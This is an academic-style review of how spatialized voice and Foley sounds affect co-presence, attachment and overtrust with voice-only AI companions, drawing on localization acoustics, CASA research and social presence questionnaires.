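# Spatial voice and environmental sound in voice-only AI companions: effects on presence, attachment and overtrust

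## How sound can place an unseen speaker in a room

A voice-only AI companion is a conversational AI that people use for company or emotional support and that they hear but do not see, through a speaker, earphones or glasses without a display. Over ordinary earphones, its voice tends to sound as if it comes from inside the listener's head. Software can make it seem to come from a particular place in the room instead. For example, a user at home in the evening might put in earphones, tell a companion about the day and hear the replies come from an empty chair on the left. Between replies, the user hears typing from the same spot, and the voice still seems to come from the chair when the user turns to look.

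Cheng, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, built a scene much like this one in a laboratory, and their 24 participants felt more strongly that the agent (the AI system they were talking to) shared the room with them. Auditory embodiment means conveying through sound alone that an agent has a body in the user's surroundings. It uses two kinds of cue, spatialization and Foley. Spatialization means processing a sound so that the listener hears it as coming from a particular place. Foley, a term from film sound, means the incidental sounds of a body acting on its surroundings, such as footsteps or typing.

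A companion that seems to be in the room may be better company, but it may also be harder to give up and easier to believe. If a sense of shared space deepens the user's bond with the system, or makes its advice seem more reliable than it is, then choices about audio processing affect how much people depend on the product. Nobody has yet shown these effects, though the acoustics are better established. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues measured neither attachment nor reliance on what the agent said, so any claim that presence leads to either has to rest on other evidence.

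### How listeners locate a sound

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. The gap is the interaural time difference, or ITD, and a common approximation, the Woodworth model, estimates it by treating the head as a rigid sphere with the ears at opposite ends of a diameter:

ITD = (r/c)(θ + sin θ)

Here r is the radius of the head, c is the speed of sound, and θ is the angle of the source from straight ahead, in radians. The two terms in the bracket, each multiplied by r, give the two parts of the extra distance to the far ear. After reaching the near ear, the wave travels a further r sin θ in a straight line until it grazes the head, then follows the curve of the head for a distance rθ to the far ear.

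With a head radius of 8.75 cm and a speed of sound of 343 m/s, r/c is 0.255 ms. For a source at 30 degrees, θ is 0.524 and sin θ is 0.5, so the delay is about 0.26 ms. For a source at 90 degrees, directly to one side, it is about 0.66 ms. Listeners can use delays this short because the smallest they can detect is around 0.01 ms, according to *Auditory localization*, a review of the field by Carlini, Bordeau and Ambard (2024). Near the front, the formula adds roughly 0.009 ms per degree, so the smallest detectable delay corresponds to about one degree. The review reports that listeners are most accurate for sounds straight ahead, which they can locate to within one to two degrees.

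The formula is only a rough guide below 1,500 Hz, where listeners mainly use the time difference. Aaronson and Hartmann (2014), in *Testing, correcting, and extending the Woodworth model for interaural time difference*, compared it with an exact calculation of how sound bends around a sphere. They found that it is strictly valid only above about 4,000 Hz, and that at 500 Hz it can be as much as 0.18 ms too low. At low frequencies, a better approximation is (3r/c) sin θ, which gives about 0.38 ms at 30 degrees and 0.77 ms at 90.

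At higher frequencies, listeners rely on differences in loudness between the ears rather than differences in arrival time. When a sound's wavelength is short compared with the head, the head partly blocks it and the far ear receives a weaker signal. Carlini and colleagues describe this level difference as robust above 4,000 Hz and useless below 1,000 Hz, where sound passes around the head almost unhindered. Between roughly 1,500 and 4,000 Hz, neither cue works well and people locate sounds least accurately.

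Both cues can be identical for sounds from different directions. A source 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and one 30 degrees to the left of straight behind both produce a 0.26 ms difference in arrival time between the ears. So does any other source on the same "cone of confusion", which opens outward from the ear and includes positions above and below. Listeners tell these directions apart mostly by how sound reflects off their shoulders, head and the folds of their outer ears, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others depending on direction. The head-related transfer function (HRTF) describes this filtering mathematically. The details that separate front from back lie at about 8,000 to 16,000 Hz, well above most of the energy in speech. It is therefore hard to convey whether a talking companion is in front of or behind the listener, though left and right are easy.

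Listeners judge how far away a speaker is largely by the ratio of direct to reflected sound. In open air, direct sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Sound reflected from walls and furniture hardly fades with distance. In one small auditorium that Carlini and colleagues cite, it lost only 1 decibel per doubling. A voice therefore changes from mostly direct sound to mostly reflected sound as it moves away. Reflections also help with externalization, the impression that a sound comes from outside the head. Without them, headphone sound often seems to come from inside the head.

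### Keeping a virtual voice in its chair

To place a companion in the room, software reproduces these cues. It assigns a position to a clean voice signal, filters the signal through the left-ear and right-ear HRTFs for that direction, adds the reflections the room would produce, and plays the result over headphones. Cheng and colleagues did this with a commercial spatial audio kit from Meta. They entered the dimensions and surface materials of their actual room. They also made the voice directional, so it became quieter and more muffled when the agent "faced" away.

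A voice that carries the echo of a different room can seem less external, less clearly distant and less plausible, as Neidhardt, Schneiderwind and Klein (2022) conclude from earlier studies in *Perceptual Matching of Room Acoustics for Auditory Augmented Reality in Small Rooms*. In *Spatial Hearing with Incongruent Visual or Auditory Room Cues*, Gil-Carvajal, Cubick and colleagues (2016) found that sounds seemed closer, though their direction did not change, when people listened in a room more reverberant than the one where the recording was made. A companion would presumably need to change the simulated reflections in its voice when its user moves from a carpeted bedroom into a tiled kitchen.

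Listeners move their heads, and the system has to account for this. Suppose the companion's chair is 30 degrees to the user's left, so the voice reaches the left ear 0.26 ms before the right. If a real person were sitting there, the delay would shrink to zero as the user turned to face the chair. Ordinary headphones keep the delay at 0.26 ms, so the voice seems to turn with the head and ends up 30 degrees to the left of the chair. Preventing this requires head tracking, which means measuring the head's orientation continuously and recomputing the filters as it moves.

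Without head tracking, a voice heard over headphones tends to seem as if it comes from inside the head. Brimijoin, Boyd and Akeroyd (2013), in *The Contribution of Head Movement to the Externalization and Internalization of Sounds*, had listeners turn their heads gently from side to side while short sentences played, and asked whether each sentence came from inside or outside the head. Listeners heard the headphone voice as outside on 65% of trials when it kept its place in the room, but on 20% when it moved with the head. Even with filters based on acoustics measured in the ears, the rate fell from 89% to 38% once the voice followed the head. Sound from real loudspeakers could also seem to come from inside the head. When the researchers steered it to track each listener's movements, the share of sounds from the front heard as external dropped from 63% to 23%.

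Measuring every customer's ears is impractical, so a consumer product is likely to use generic HRTFs. Hendrickx, Stitt and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of head tracking on the externalization of speech stimuli*, tested generic HRTFs on ten professional sound engineers, using a recorded voice reading a Baudelaire poem. Tracked head turns did most to make the voice sound external when it was in front of or behind the listener, and the benefit persisted after the head had stopped moving. Voices at the side sounded external with or without tracking, as long as the listener kept still. Even with tracking, eight of the ten engineers gave the voice straight ahead an average of 2.5 or less on a scale where 2 meant "at my ear, or on my skull" and 3 meant just outside the head. A virtual companion's voice is therefore much easier to place beside the user than opposite.

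### Where hearing falls short

Even with perfect rendering, human hearing limits how precisely a user can locate a voice. In the studies that Carlini and colleagues review, the error is one to two degrees for sounds straight ahead and about 20 degrees for sounds directly to the side, which is about 35 cm at a distance of one metre. A user can tell that the companion is in the chair and not at the door, but could hardly tell whether a sound comes from its mouth or its laptop. People judge distance even less precisely. They are most accurate at around one metre, and tend to overestimate shorter distances and underestimate longer ones.

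Front-back confusion is the more damaging error, because the user can hear the companion behind them when it should be in front, or the reverse. McLachlan, Majdak and colleagues (2023) note in *Dynamic spectral cues do not affect human sound localization* that it is common when the head is still. Moving the head helps to resolve it, because when a listener turns to the right, a source in front shifts towards the left ear and a source behind shifts towards the right. In *Sound localization with head movement*, McAnally and Martin (2014) measured how far listeners need to turn, using loudspeakers and noises chosen to be hard to locate. A turn of as little as 4 degrees reduced the confusions significantly, and with wider turns they fell towards zero.

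However, people do not always turn their heads, even when the system would respond. *Usability of Individualized Head-Related Transfer Functions in Virtual Reality* reports that, in virtual reality with head tracking on, listeners confused front and back in 27% of responses with HRTFs from a dummy head and in none with HRTFs matched to the listener. Carlini and colleagues consider the problem particularly serious with bone-conduction headphones, which send vibrations through the skull and bypass the outer ear. Cheng and colleagues used this type of headphone because it leaves the ears open to the real sounds of the room.

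Vision is a harder problem for anyone who wants to simulate a body, since more accurate audio does not remove it. People hear a ventriloquist's voice as coming from the puppet whose mouth moves. How far sight shifts a sound's apparent position depends on how reliable each sense is at that moment and on whether the listener expects sight and sound to have a common source, according to Bruns's (2019) review, *The Ventriloquist Illusion as a Tool to Study Multisensory Processing*. Sight can also change how far away a sound seems. *Auditory distance perception in humans* describes an experiment in which small lights, 30% nearer or farther than a burst of noise, drew the apparent position of the noise towards them.

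When an invisible companion's voice comes from a chair, the user can see that the chair is empty. Some participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues blamed this conflict for their confusion about where the agent was. But vision could also help. If the software places a typing sound slightly wrong, a real laptop on the table might make the sound seem to come from the laptop. Bruns also cites experiments in which imagining a visual object shifted where people heard a sound, much as seeing a real one would. Picturing the companion in the chair might therefore help a user keep hearing it there, but no one seems to have tested this with an AI agent.

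### What Foley adds

Spatialized speech tells the user where a voice is but leaves open what kind of thing is producing it, so location alone does not give the voice a body. A smart speaker on a shelf provides accurate spatial cues because it is physically in the room. Its reflections are right, its sound stays put when the listener turns, and the listener's own ears filter the sound, yet the listener still hears a device on a shelf.

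Foley sounds can suggest that a speaker has a body. Footsteps imply weight and legs, and typing implies hands, a keyboard and some purpose. Laurie Heller, a Carnegie Mellon University psychologist who worked on the 2026 experiment, gives a film example in Spice's *The AI Is in the Room*, the university's own account. She says that when an actor in a leather jacket sits down at a bar, the audience expects the jacket to rustle and the stool to squeak, and a soundtrack without those noises seems unrealistic. In a film, the noises only confirm a body the camera has already shown, but for a voice-only companion they have to suggest one without any image.

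Foley also ties the agent to objects in the room. Cheng and colleagues placed each sound at a matching object, so that keyboard clicks came from a physical laptop and the squeak of a pen from a whiteboard. They linked footsteps to the agent's speed and added faint clothing sounds at the height of the feet and waist. They recorded the sounds themselves because generated and library sounds did not blend convincingly with the space. A user who knows where the laptop is can work out where the agent must be, even if hearing alone would have been 20 degrees off. Speech reveals the agent's position only while it is speaking, but sounds such as turning pages can keep it audibly present during a silence.

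The sound of typing suggests that the agent has a body, but also that it is busy with something else, and in the experiment the Foley sounds made the agent seem less attentive.

### The argument in six premises

The concern about these cues is that they could lead people to become too attached to a companion, or to trust it too much. Those are separate outcomes. Someone may grow very fond of a companion and ignore its advice, or follow the advice of a system they would not miss for a moment, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The full argument runs as follows:

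1. People respond socially to machines, even when they know that they are dealing with a machine.
2. Spatialization and Foley raise co-presence, the sense that oneself and another are in the same place, with an agent the user cannot see.
3. The effect carries over from the laboratory to products that people use for months, in rooms full of other noises.
4. Greater presence increases attachment, a bond in which a person seeks closeness to a particular figure, turns to it for comfort and suffers distress at losing it.
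5. Greater presence increases overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its reliability or its operator's interests warrant.
6. The companies that operate companions have reason to exploit these effects.

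## Whether people treat machines as social actors

The first premise is that people respond socially to machines. If it is false, better acoustics will not make a voice in the chair feel like company. The evidence for it begins with experiments at Stanford University in the early 1990s, which used desktop computers that did little more than show text and ask questions. Researchers still rely on these experiments. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), which argues that the language models behind today's chatbots are becoming a new kind of social actor, treats the Stanford finding as established.

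### What the Media Equation claims

The Media Equation is the claim that people respond to media as they do to real people and places. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, supported it with 35 studies and stated it in a strong form: "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." They held that experience does not weaken the response, which they reported in children, students, business people and technology experts. They accepted that people can reason their way out of it, as a frightened filmgoer does by repeating that it is only a movie, but this takes effort, is hard to keep up, and tends to fail when people are tired or distracted.

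Their explanation is evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so human brains evolved to respond to social behaviour as if it came from a person, and a few decades of computing are too short to change that. The CASA ("computers are social actors") research programme tests this claim on computers. Researchers take a known finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and run the experiment again.

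The Media Equation is easy to confuse with anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Anthropomorphism is a belief, and Reeves and Nass thought it rare. Someone who thanks a smart speaker out of habit, without believing it cares, fits the Media Equation but is not anthropomorphising. The distinction took time to settle. *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk abstract (Nass, 1992), still described such behaviour in people who knew computers well as anthropomorphism.

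Telling users of a companion that they are talking to an AI can correct a false belief, but it may not change their social response if that response never depended on the belief. Researchers also cannot test the Media Equation by asking people whether they treat machines socially, since people who do so are likely to deny it.

### The politeness experiment

People tend to give kinder answers to someone who asks "How am I doing?" than to a third party who asks about that person. The best-known CASA experiment, which Nass and two colleagues published in 1994, tested whether people show computers the same courtesy.

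A computer presented each participant with 20 facts about American life, then gave a test, marked it and displayed praise for its own teaching. Some participants rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine elsewhere. With ten people per condition, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. Ratings on the same computer also varied less from person to person, as polite answers do. In another version of the experiment, people who answered on paper were as frank as those who had changed machines.

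Afterwards, the participants were sure that they had not been polite to a computer and never would be. Reeves and Nass also considered whether the politeness was meant for the programmer, but none of the participants reported thinking about one. Those who used two machines assumed that the same person had programmed both, so they would have had the same reason to be polite on either.

The test statistic implies that the 1.1-point gap between the two groups of ten is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is large. Effects of that size in very small samples often shrink in replications. The first direct replication came almost three decades later.

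Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original scripts with 132 participants, whose average age was 23. Average ratings were 5.7 both for participants who answered on the same computer and for those who answered on a different one, and ratings on the same computer were no more uniform. The standardised difference was -0.03, with a rough 95% interval from -0.38 to 0.32, so the replication rules out anything like the original effect but could have missed a small one. If the response were automatic, universal and immune to experience, as the strong form of the Media Equation holds, it should have appeared here too, so the strong form is wrong, at least for politeness to a desktop computer.

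Heyselaar acknowledges that the replication used a modern computer instead of the original model and tested only politeness, one of many social behaviours that CASA researchers have studied. Participants may also have assumed that the two machines shared data over the internet, and so been polite to both. The ratings are consistent with this, since both groups scored the computer about as highly as the polite group had in 1994. But this is weak support, because Dutch participants in 2022 may have rated more generously than Stanford undergraduates did in 1994.

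When a machine is networked, it is also unclear whom a user is being polite to. The encyclopaedia entry *Computers are social actors* describes a 2011 study by Hong and Sundar, who found that people using cloud services judged the system by the company providing it rather than by the machine in front of them. Companions usually run on remote servers too. A voice with a fixed place in the room might draw the user's attention back to something local, but this is conjecture.

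### Whether the effect was only novelty

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. The original participants used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing. A machine that taught them, marked their answers and praised itself was new to them.

In support, Heyselaar notes that later studies found social responses to a talking car navigation system in 2005, a lost robot asking for help in 2016 and Amazon's Alexa in 2020, but not to a text-based system in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This division into new and familiar technologies is not very convincing. Heyselaar counts robots as new in 2016 and familiar in 2021, although they hardly became common in homes between those years, and counts Alexa as new six years after its launch. Unless researchers measure familiarity separately, they can explain almost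 any result by calling the technology new or familiar afterwards.

Studies that follow the same users over time give better evidence. Heyselaar cites work in which children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but lost the advantage after three weeks. In another study, people talked repeatedly to a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and rated both its likeability and their intimacy with it lower after each conversation. Mitsuku was far less capable than current systems, however, so the decline may have come more from its limitations than from the novelty wearing off. By contrast, *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) describes a smartphone agent whose users felt no trust or partnership at first but developed both over two months.

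A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect but that older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. This last group is from roughly the same generation as the undergraduates of 1994, which fits the original result. The preprint gives familiarity as the likely cause, suggesting that younger people have become desensitised to social cues from computers. But people in their forties have also used computers for decades, so the amount of exposure cannot be the whole explanation. Growing up with machines that behave socially may matter, but comparing age groups at a single point in time cannot separate its effects from those of age itself. The finding also needs replication because the effect is concentrated in such a narrow age band.

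If novelty does explain the effect, first-session studies of located voices could overstate how strongly people respond to a companion they are meant to use for months. Hardly anyone has heard an AI system typing at their kitchen table, so the response would be strongest in the first session.

### When the machine talks

The computer in Heyselaar's 2023 replication had no voice and called itself "this computer" rather than "I", because the original researchers had removed as many human cues as they could. The lack of cues made the 1994 result more impressive. It also limits what the failed replication can show about a companion that speaks fluently, says "I" and asks how the user's day went. The replication refutes the claim that everyone responds socially to every computer, but it does not settle how people respond to a voice.

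The Stanford researchers also tested voices. *Are people polite to computers?*, a 1999 paper by Nass, Moon and Carney, reports two experiments with 30 people each, one using text and the other using computers with voices, which produced the same politeness. Reeves and Nass noted that the voice made the interaction no more social than text had, and concluded that it takes very little to set off a social response. If that still holds, the failure of the text version in 2022 casts doubt on the voice result too. It may not hold, because people who have learned to ignore text on a screen could still react to speech.

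*Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reports that users treated different voices as distinct agents. People may therefore identify a companion more by its voice than by the device it comes from. If so, it would be easier to move the voice from a speaker to a chair without users thinking it belongs to someone else.

The closest modern test of politeness used an Amazon Echo smart speaker. In the first experiment of the dissertation *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022), 100 people talked to the device, which then thanked them, apologised for a failed interaction or blamed them for it. The Echo asked participants to rate it aloud, and they later rated it again on a separate computer. They rated it as friendlier when answering the Echo itself. Among those it had thanked, for example, the average friendliness rating was 5.35 to the Echo and 4.96 on the computer. Competence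 ratings showed no such difference overall.

The result suggests that people are still polite to machines when speaking to them, but the comparison is less tightly controlled than in the original study. Each participant gave both ratings, always speaking the first and typing the second, and might have been more generous aloud for reasons other than politeness to the Echo. Half of them had never used a voice assistant, so novelty may also have affected the ratings. Schneider found no sign that experienced users rated the device differently, but counted anyone with more than about six weeks of use as experienced and did not test whether experience changed the gap between spoken and typed ratings.

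Rudeness had a wider effect than politeness. Participants the Echo had blamed rated its performance 1.19 points lower than those it had thanked, although it had done the same task in the same way. In three further experiments, Schneider found that people were more helpful towards a smart speaker on their own team, applied gender stereotypes to it based on its voice, and returned help it had given them. The four experiments involved 407 people in total.

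None of this work isolates the effect of the word "I". Schneider, drawing on Nass and Scott Brave's 2005 book on speech interfaces, suggests that a system that refers to itself as a distinct entity encourages users to think it has goals, a personality or even a mind. Those users would be anthropomorphizing the system as well as responding out of habit, and people probably do both with an AI companion.

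### How agents compare with people

CASA experiments usually compare one machine with another, or with a sheet of paper, so they can show that people respond socially to machines but not how strong that response is compared with the response to a person. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison, reviewing 162 studies and pooling 146 of them in a meta-analysis. In each study, people interacted with a partner they believed to be human or artificial, while the researchers kept the task and the partner's performance the same. In some studies, a hidden person controlled the "agent" or an algorithm played the "human".

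The pooled differences below are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative figure means a weaker response to the agent.

| Response | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing agency to the partner | -0.71 | -1.16 to -0.25 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | -0.65 | -0.82 to -0.48 |
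| Perceived competence | -0.46 | -0.61 to -0.30 |
| Likeability | -0.35 | -0.54 to -0.16 |
| Social presence | -0.28 | -0.52 to -0.05 |
| Stated trust | -0.11 | -0.23 to 0.01 |
| Behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner | -0.02 | -0.16 to 0.12 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | -0.16 to 0.21 |

People were clearly less generous to agents than to humans and less inclined to see agents as acting on purpose. These differences contradict the idea that media equal real life, which would put every figure in the table close to zero. Yet people relied on agents as much as on humans and disclosed as much about themselves to either. The disclosure result is the most relevant to companions, because a user does not have to regard the system as a person to confide in it.

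The gap in social presence, the sense of being with another social being, is small. Zhou and colleagues warn that this estimate is based on nine studies and changes with how they handle missing results. The gap in likeability almost disappeared, at -0.06, in studies where the agent and the human looked alike. A voice-only companion has no appearance to reveal that it is a machine, but its voice might still reveal it.

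The results for trust were similar whether or not the agent had a visible body, and people judged physical agents such as robots further below humans in competence (-0.67) than they judged virtual agents (-0.23). This is some evidence against the idea that giving a companion an audible body will make people trust it more. But the comparison is indirect, because robots look and move unlike people, while footsteps can sound entirely human.

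The trust figures do not show that people trust machines too much. If a human and an agent each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and participants accept 90 answers from each, the difference in trust is zero, but participants have accepted at least 20 wrong answers from each. If they accept only 50 from each, the difference is still zero, but they trust both too little. The two partners in these studies performed equally well, so a sensible person might trust them equally. Overtrust also depends on whose interests the system serves, which a comparison of equally able partners leaves out.

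Most of the studies involved a single meeting under controlled conditions, and none used generative AI, the technology behind current chatbots, so the results describe older, mostly scripted agents. When people only imagined an encounter from a written description, they expected much less warmth and responsiveness from an agent than from a human (-0.71), but in live interactions the difference was not significant (0.08). Surveys that ask people how they would feel about an AI companion may therefore underestimate how they will feel once they have talked to one.

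### What the rival explanations predict for a located voice

Xu, Chen and Huang point out in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* that researchers still disagree about why people respond socially to machines. The competing explanations lead to different expectations about how people will respond to a voice that seems to come from a chair.

The original explanation for why people treat machines as social actors is mindless habit. People learn scripts for dealing with each other, such as how to greet someone or order a drink, and enough social cues will trigger a script before they stop to think. Gambino and colleagues note that nobody has defined how many cues are enough, though they doubt that gluing googly eyes to a stapler would do it. The machine also has to seem like the source of what it says, rather than a channel for someone else's words, like a telephone. A companion that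 talks fluently about the user's day would already meet both conditions, so giving its voice a location should have little effect on whether people respond socially.

Location could still affect how people respond, because the social script they apply to a machine would include the rules of human company. Reeves and Nass write that closeness intensifies an encounter, so a kind remark means more from nearby, but a stranger who comes too close causes anxiety or hostility. If the same applies to sound, placing a companion's voice at the user's shoulder would intensify the user's reaction to it, whether good or bad. Reeves and Nass also advise designers never to let an on-screen character turn its back on the user without announcing it, since users find this impolite. An agent that types while its user is talking breaks a similar rule, and some participants in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues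 called theirs rude or distracted.

Gambino and colleagues propose instead that people have learned separate scripts for machines. Someone who has owned a smart speaker for years may give it short commands and feel no need to say goodbye, just as mindlessly as they would greet a neighbour. A voice that seems to come from an empty chair does not fit that script. Its user might at first treat it with human manners, then develop new habits after learning what the agent can and cannot do. This account predicts that behaviour will change over time but not in which direction, since that would depend on how convincingly the agent kept acting like a person. Long-term users should also differ from new ones, whereas the original theory predicts no difference.

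Different responses may also have different thresholds. In the Threshold Model of Social Influence, which Zhou and colleagues describe, automatic reactions depend on how realistic the behaviour is, while deliberate ones are stronger when people believe a human is behind it. Realistic footsteps might then make users turn their heads or avoid sitting in the companion's chair, without making them feel they owe it anything. The low generosity towards agents in the meta-analysis fits this model. The results for trust and self-disclosure fit it less well, because both are largely deliberate, yet people trusted agents and confided in them as much as they did humans.

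People may respond socially to machines because they feel that someone is there, a feeling known as social presence. If so, spatialization and Foley that strengthen this feeling should also lead users to be more polite, help more and confide more. If people respond out of habit instead, a user could feel much more strongly that the companion was in the room and treat it no differently. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to vary how present the agent seems and measure a social behaviour separately from presence.

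## What it means for an agent to feel present

To test whether presence changes how people treat a companion, researchers need to measure presence by itself, but they have disagreed for fifty years about what to measure. In *Social Presence*, Kreijns, Xu and Weidlich (2021) list definitions from 28 publications, most of them about online education. Some define social presence as a feeling of being with someone, others as a skill in coming across as a real person online, and others as the emotional bonds within a group.

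### From the medium to the other mind

John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie introduced the idea of social presence in a 1976 book about telecommunications in business. They defined it as how much the other person stands out in an interaction, and how much the relationship stands out as a result. They considered it a quality of the medium, so a video link would have more of it than a telephone, whoever was talking. To measure it, they had people rate each medium on four scales: unsociable to sociable, insensitive to sensitive, cold to warm, and impersonal to personal. Kreijns and colleagues object that such ratings measure people's attitude to a medium rather than how real the other person seems.

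Presence doesn't depend only on the medium, since a companion that ignored everything the user said would feel less present than one that responded, even through the same earphones. The relationship also seems to matter. Harms (2004), in *The Effects of Media Type and Personal Relationship on Perceptions*, randomly paired 262 people with a friend or a stranger. Each pair agreed on a ranking of items for surviving in a desert, working face to face or over video, audio or text. Friends reported more co-presence than strangers (6.18 against 5.91 on a seven-point scale), while the medium made no significant difference. This complicates the argument that presence deepens attachment, because an existing bond seems to increase presence too.

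In 1997, Matthew Lombard and Theresa Ditton described presence as an illusion of non-mediation, in which people stop noticing the technology that carries an experience. A listener who forgets the earphones and hears a voice coming from a nearby chair fits this description. However, the idea suits a phone call better than an AI companion. A caller who forgets the telephone is still talking to a real person somewhere. An agent has no body or location behind the equipment, so the illusion has to supply those as well.

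Frank Biocca shifted the emphasis to how people perceive another mind. In his account, social presence depends on how easily a person seems to have access to another's intelligence, intentions and sensory impressions, according to *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018), which covers 152 studies. This access only has to be felt, so a user can have a strong sense of what a companion intends, whether or not it intends anything. In *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence*, Biocca, Harms and Burgoon (2003) reviewed the competing theories and proposed criteria for a better measure.

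### The parts of the questionnaire

The Networked Minds questionnaire, which Biocca and Harms developed from this work, divides social presence into parts that researchers can score separately. Cheng and colleagues used five of these parts in their experiment on located voices and Foley. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Part | What it covers | Example |
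|---|---|---|
| Co-presence | Whether user and agent seem to share the same surroundings | "I was often aware of the agent in the room." |
| Attentional allocation | How much attention each gives the other | "The agent remained focused on me throughout our interaction." |
| Message understanding | Whether each understands what the other says | "It was easy to understand the agent." |
| Affective understanding | Whether each can tell the other's emotions and attitudes | "I could tell how the agent felt." |
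| Affective interdependence | Whether each one's emotions and attitudes affect the other's | "The agent's attitudes influenced how I felt." |

They left out a sixth part, behavioural interdependence (how much each one's actions depend on the other's), because their participants had no joint task.

The statements come in pairs, one about the user and one about the agent. A user's answers to the two statements about attention can differ a good deal. Footsteps behind a user, for example, might make it hard to concentrate on the agent, even if the agent still seemed to be listening closely. Both answers count towards attentional allocation, but only the one about the agent measures perceived attention, which is how far the user feels that the agent is attending to them.

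Co-presence means different things in different versions of the questionnaire. Cheng and colleagues used statements about sharing a room. *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence* (Harms and Biocca, 2004) uses statements about noticing, such as "I noticed (my partner)". Someone engrossed in a phone call could score high on noticing and low on sharing a room, so a finding about one kind of co-presence may not hold for the other.

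### What presence is not

Social presence, the feeling that an agent is there with the user, is easy to confuse with telepresence, the feeling of being transported somewhere else. A virtual reality headset may make its wearer feel they are on a beach, whereas a located voice may make a user at home feel that the agent is there with them. Immersive equipment generally increases telepresence, but Oh and colleagues found that only two of ten studies comparing immersive with ordinary displays reported a difference in social presence. This count does not measure how large the differences were. They did not conduct a meta-analysis because the studies measured presence in so many ways, and they did not assess the quality of each study.

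Presence also differs from anthropomorphism. People can sense a cat in a dark bedroom without attributing human traits to it. Conversely, a user might be convinced that a chatbot has feelings and still think of it as being in a data centre.

Feeling that someone is present also doesn't mean liking them. In one study that Oh and colleagues cite, greater presence made people agree more with a politician they already liked, but not with one they didn't like. Some measures of presence nevertheless include liking. The 1976 scales treat warmth as a sign of presence, and a later questionnaire for online students includes the statement "I enjoyed the online course". Hassanein and Head, who linked social presence on a shopping website to trust, defined it as a sense of human warmth and sociability. Presence scores from measures like these may correlate with fondness or trust partly because the questions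 overlap. The co-presence statements in the Networked Minds questionnaire avoid this problem because none of them mentions warmth or enjoyment.

Feeling that someone is there also differs from believing it. Footsteps may startle a user in an empty flat even when the user knows that the sound comes from the earphones. In some studies, researchers told participants that their partner was either a person or a computer program. About half of the studies of this kind that Oh and colleagues reviewed found that this made no difference to social presence, which is consistent with the small gap between agents and humans in the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues.

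### Being here and paying attention

Most people talking to a friend on the telephone would presumably agree that the friend was focused on them but disagree that the two of them were in the same room. The study by Harms measured co-presence as noticing the other person, and friends who could only hear each other scored 6.03, close to the 6.25 of friends who met face to face. The participants had seen each other in a waiting area and knew that their partner was nearby, which may have narrowed the gap. The wording of the measure probably mattered too, since a voice on the line is easy to notice.

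An agent can seem to be in the same room as the listener without seeming attentive. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, one participant described the agent as sharing the room but distracted and trying to multitask. Another thought it sounded busy at its own place, as if the participant had phoned it, so for that listener the sounds suggested inattention without creating co-presence.

Foley can raise co-presence and lower perceived attention because a sound such as typing on a laptop suggests that the agent is nearby but occupied. The sound of someone pulling up a chair might suggest both presence and attention, but the experiment included no activities like that.

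A single score for social presence would hide this trade-off, because a sound that raises co-presence by one point and lowers attention by one point leaves their average unchanged. In Harms's study, people who reported more co-presence also tended to report more attention, with a correlation of 0.45. But that correlation may partly reflect some people giving high ratings to everything, and it does not predict how adding a particular sound would affect either rating.

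Co-presence depends on a listener's awareness of another person, not on where that person is. Someone standing silently behind a listener may be paying close attention, but the listener feels no co-presence until a sound, such as a creaking floorboard, reveals them. Once the listener knows that someone is there, the feeling can presumably outlast the sound. In one experiment that Oh and colleagues describe, being physically close to a partner increased social presence when the two could not see each other, but not when they could. Those partners were real people, who stayed where they were when they stopped talking. When a voice-only companion falls silent, the feeling that it is still there depends entirely on the user's memory and expectations.

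A recording can create a feeling of company that the listener knows to be false. A person who plays recorded footsteps to deter burglars might briefly feel that someone is in the hall, but would be unlikely to feel listened to, because a recording does not respond. The Foley in Cheng and colleagues' 2026 experiment did not respond to the listener either. It consisted of fixed sequences of recorded sounds, and the AI model that produced the agent's speech had no information about these sounds.

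Oh and colleagues found that social presence rose most consistently when a virtual character's behaviour showed awareness of the other person, for example by nodding at the right moments. Realistic appearance had mixed effects. Making a voice-only companion's environmental sounds respond to the user might therefore increase presence more than making them more realistic. For example, the sound of typing could stop when the user begins to speak.

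### Whether the questionnaire measures presence

Half of the co-presence statements are about the agent's side of the encounter, such as "The agent was often aware of me in the room." A user who thinks the agent has no mind can reject all of these or answer as if it had one. Suppose two users feel equally strongly that the agent is in the room, and both score 6 on the four statements about themselves. Their different views of AI alone could lead one to score 1 on the four about the agent and the other to score 6, giving averages of 3.5 and 6.

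This matters less when each participant hears every version of the agent, as in the 2026 experiment, because a person's consistent way of answering largely cancels out when the versions are compared. A change in answering caused by the sounds themselves would not cancel out. Hearing an agent pour a glass of water might encourage a sceptic to answer as if it had a mind, and the score would then partly reflect anthropomorphism. Cheng and colleagues reported the statements about the user and the agent separately, which makes this easier to check.

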